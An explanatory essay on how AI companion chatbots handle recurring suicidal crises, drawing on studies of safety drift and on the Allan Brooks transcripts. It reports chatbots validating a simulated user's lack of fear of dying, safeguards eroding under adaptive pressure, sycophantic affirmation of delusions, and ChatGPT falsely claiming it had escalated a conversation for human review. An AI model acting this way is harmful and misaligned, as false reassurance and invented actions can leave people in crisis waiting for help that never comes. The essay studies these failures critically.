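First, a companion should not treat a crisis as normal because it has become familiar. This might happen after a user has said the same words for 30 nights, but chatbots can do it even within one conversation. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a simulated elderly widow who said she sometimes wished God would take her, and later that she was not afraid of dying. The chatbot, Grok 4.3, told her that it was okay not to be afraid of dying any more. The evaluators counted the risk as recognised in that conversation, so recognition alone did not produce a safe reply.

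The check can be as short as two questions. Dana's companion asked whether tonight was different and whether she might act on her thoughts. The first question acknowledges the history, but a user could answer "the same as usual" despite having a new plan, so the companion needs to ask the second too.

The rule about rejected suggestions needs an exception for danger. A companion can reasonably drop breathing exercises after one refusal, but it should keep recommending emergency help when someone may act tonight. The chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested made this distinction poorly. When the simulated user expressed an intention to act, they kept recommending outside help for only 1.26 more refusals, out of a possible ten, than when the user passively wished to be dead. Newer versions also stopped doing so sooner than older ones in all five product lines the researchers could compare.

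An AI companion that remembers past conversations can ask a more useful question about strengths. Mishara and Côté found that responders talked about frequent callers' problems but almost never about the callers themselves. The companion can ask Owen, "What got you through last Tuesday?", which is about something he did. He may find "What are your strengths?" impossible to answer in the middle of the night.

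Talking openly about the pattern works best outside the worst moments. The companion could say early one evening, "We've talked about this on 14 nights this month. Are these conversations helping, or is something missing?" The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues gives some support for this openness, since participants ranked honesty above warmth. But the companion should add that Owen can still talk to it at night. Samaritans told Helen Timson about her calling pattern only after restricting her, and she took it as a punishment.

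### Do safeguards hold up over time?

A companion may follow these rules at first and drift away from them later. *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations of up to 20 turns between 50 virtual patients and three chatbots, and looked for the first reply that crossed a boundary, such as promising that the patient would definitely be fine or acting as their doctor. The first breach came at turn 9.2 on average when the patient followed a fixed script, and at turn 4.6 when the patient adapted to the chatbot's replies and pressed on its weak points.

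This does not quite prove that safeguards wear down, because a chatbot with the same small chance of a breach in every reply would also tend to fail partway through a long conversation. Cheng and colleagues stopped each conversation at the first breach, so they could not see whether later replies were worse. The models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, are also old now.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) measured every reply from three open-weight models and found that the share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the start to 15–44% by the fifty-first reply. However, the simulated user was seeking dangerous information rather than comfort. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety features can degrade in long chats. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reported that Grok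 and Gemini encouraged a simulated user's delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model were more careful.

A recurring crisis usually spans many conversations, but few tests do. Min and colleagues came closest to testing one. They built simulated users from the chat histories of 22 real people and ran 14,256 simulations of 60 sessions each. Two-thirds of the simulations included a crisis halfway through, involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. In half of the simulations with a crisis, the user returned to it one to three times. The assistant could remember earlier sessions throughout.

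The assistant rarely gave harmful advice. It more often gave advice too early, such as urging longer-term steps on someone who was not ready for them. Its advice was premature 7.4% of the time after a crisis and 2.3% of the time in comparable calm periods. Premature advice was most common when the user's recovery had stalled (18%, against 10% when the user was recovering steadily). People whose crises keep returning may resemble the users whose recovery stalled, so an assistant may be most likely to rush them.

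The assistant also left out support that clinicians expected, most often following up or planning next steps. After a suicidal crisis, it left out expected support in 59% of sessions where the user never mentioned the crisis again and 31% where they did. The 59% figure is hard to judge because someone who has gone back to asking about recipes may not want a reminder, and Min and colleagues warn that unprompted follow-up could be unwelcome.

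AI models played the users and judged most of the replies, and the study tested only one assistant. Every version had memory, so we can't tell from the results whether memory helps. A better test would compare three assistants with the same simulated users: one with their full history, one with a short agreed plan and one with no memory. The short plan might do best, because the companion could start a fresh conversation each night without making the user start again.

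### The Brooks transcripts

Detecting a crisis is of little use if nobody acts on it. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. Over about three weeks and 300 hours of conversation, it told him that the fate of the world was in his hands. Brooks was delusional, not suicidal, but the failures that followed could also affect someone in a suicidal crisis.

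Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed more than a million words of transcripts with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reports that when he later applied OpenAI's own safety tools to ChatGPT's messages, the tools repeatedly flagged them. In one sample of 200 messages, more than 85% showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was special, according to the news report *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*.

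These flags are less prone to false alarms than flags on users, because they describe what the chatbot did in most of its messages rather than a rare condition in a person. A tool could still repeatedly misread one style of conversation, but 170 flags in 200 messages would justify having a person review the conversation. It is unclear whether OpenAI was running the tools on live conversations at the time. Adler told Fortune that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop" (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*).

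When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now", and a few hours later it claimed that the conversation was awaiting human review. Both claims were false. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could neither request a human review nor see whether automatic flags existed. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, whose first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. OpenAI told Fortune that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

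A false promise like this could be fatal in a suicidal crisis, because the person might stop looking for help and wait for someone who isn't coming. A companion should never claim to have alerted anyone unless the company's system has confirmed the alert. Adler recommends giving chatbots an up-to-date list of their features and regularly testing whether they describe those features honestly.

### When should a human step in?

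Human reviewers cannot read every flagged conversation. In the invented example, 11,410 flags a week at ten minutes each would take about 1,900 hours, or roughly 50 full-time staff for every million users. The companion's own questions therefore have to come first, and a person should step in when:

- **The user may act soon or cannot say they will stay safe.** They need emergency services or a crisis line immediately.
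- **The user asks for a person.** The companion should help them reach one without first making them prove that they need it.
- **The pattern is getting worse.** If Owen's crises move from every second night to every night, or the steps in his plan stop working, he needs a clinician or someone he trusts within days.
- **The companion cannot judge the danger.** A user's answers may contradict each other, or the user may stop replying after saying something alarming.
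- **The user says the AI has harmed them.** A trained member of staff should read the report, which apparently did not happen for Brooks.

No study has established exact thresholds for any of these. Frequent crises at a steady rate are not on the list because they call for slower help, such as planned contact with a therapist who knows about the suicidal thoughts. An emergency response every few nights could teach the user to stop mentioning those thoughts.

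Anyone who steps in also needs to know Owen's history. A reviewer who sees only his fourteenth conversation might mistake it for a first crisis, or see nothing alarming and close the case. With Owen's permission, the company could show the reviewer his plan and the dates of his earlier crises, but not the full transcripts. The companion should tell Owen who will read this and how soon they are likely to reply. If no reviewer is available, it should say so, keep talking to him and tell him the quickest way to reach someone who is.
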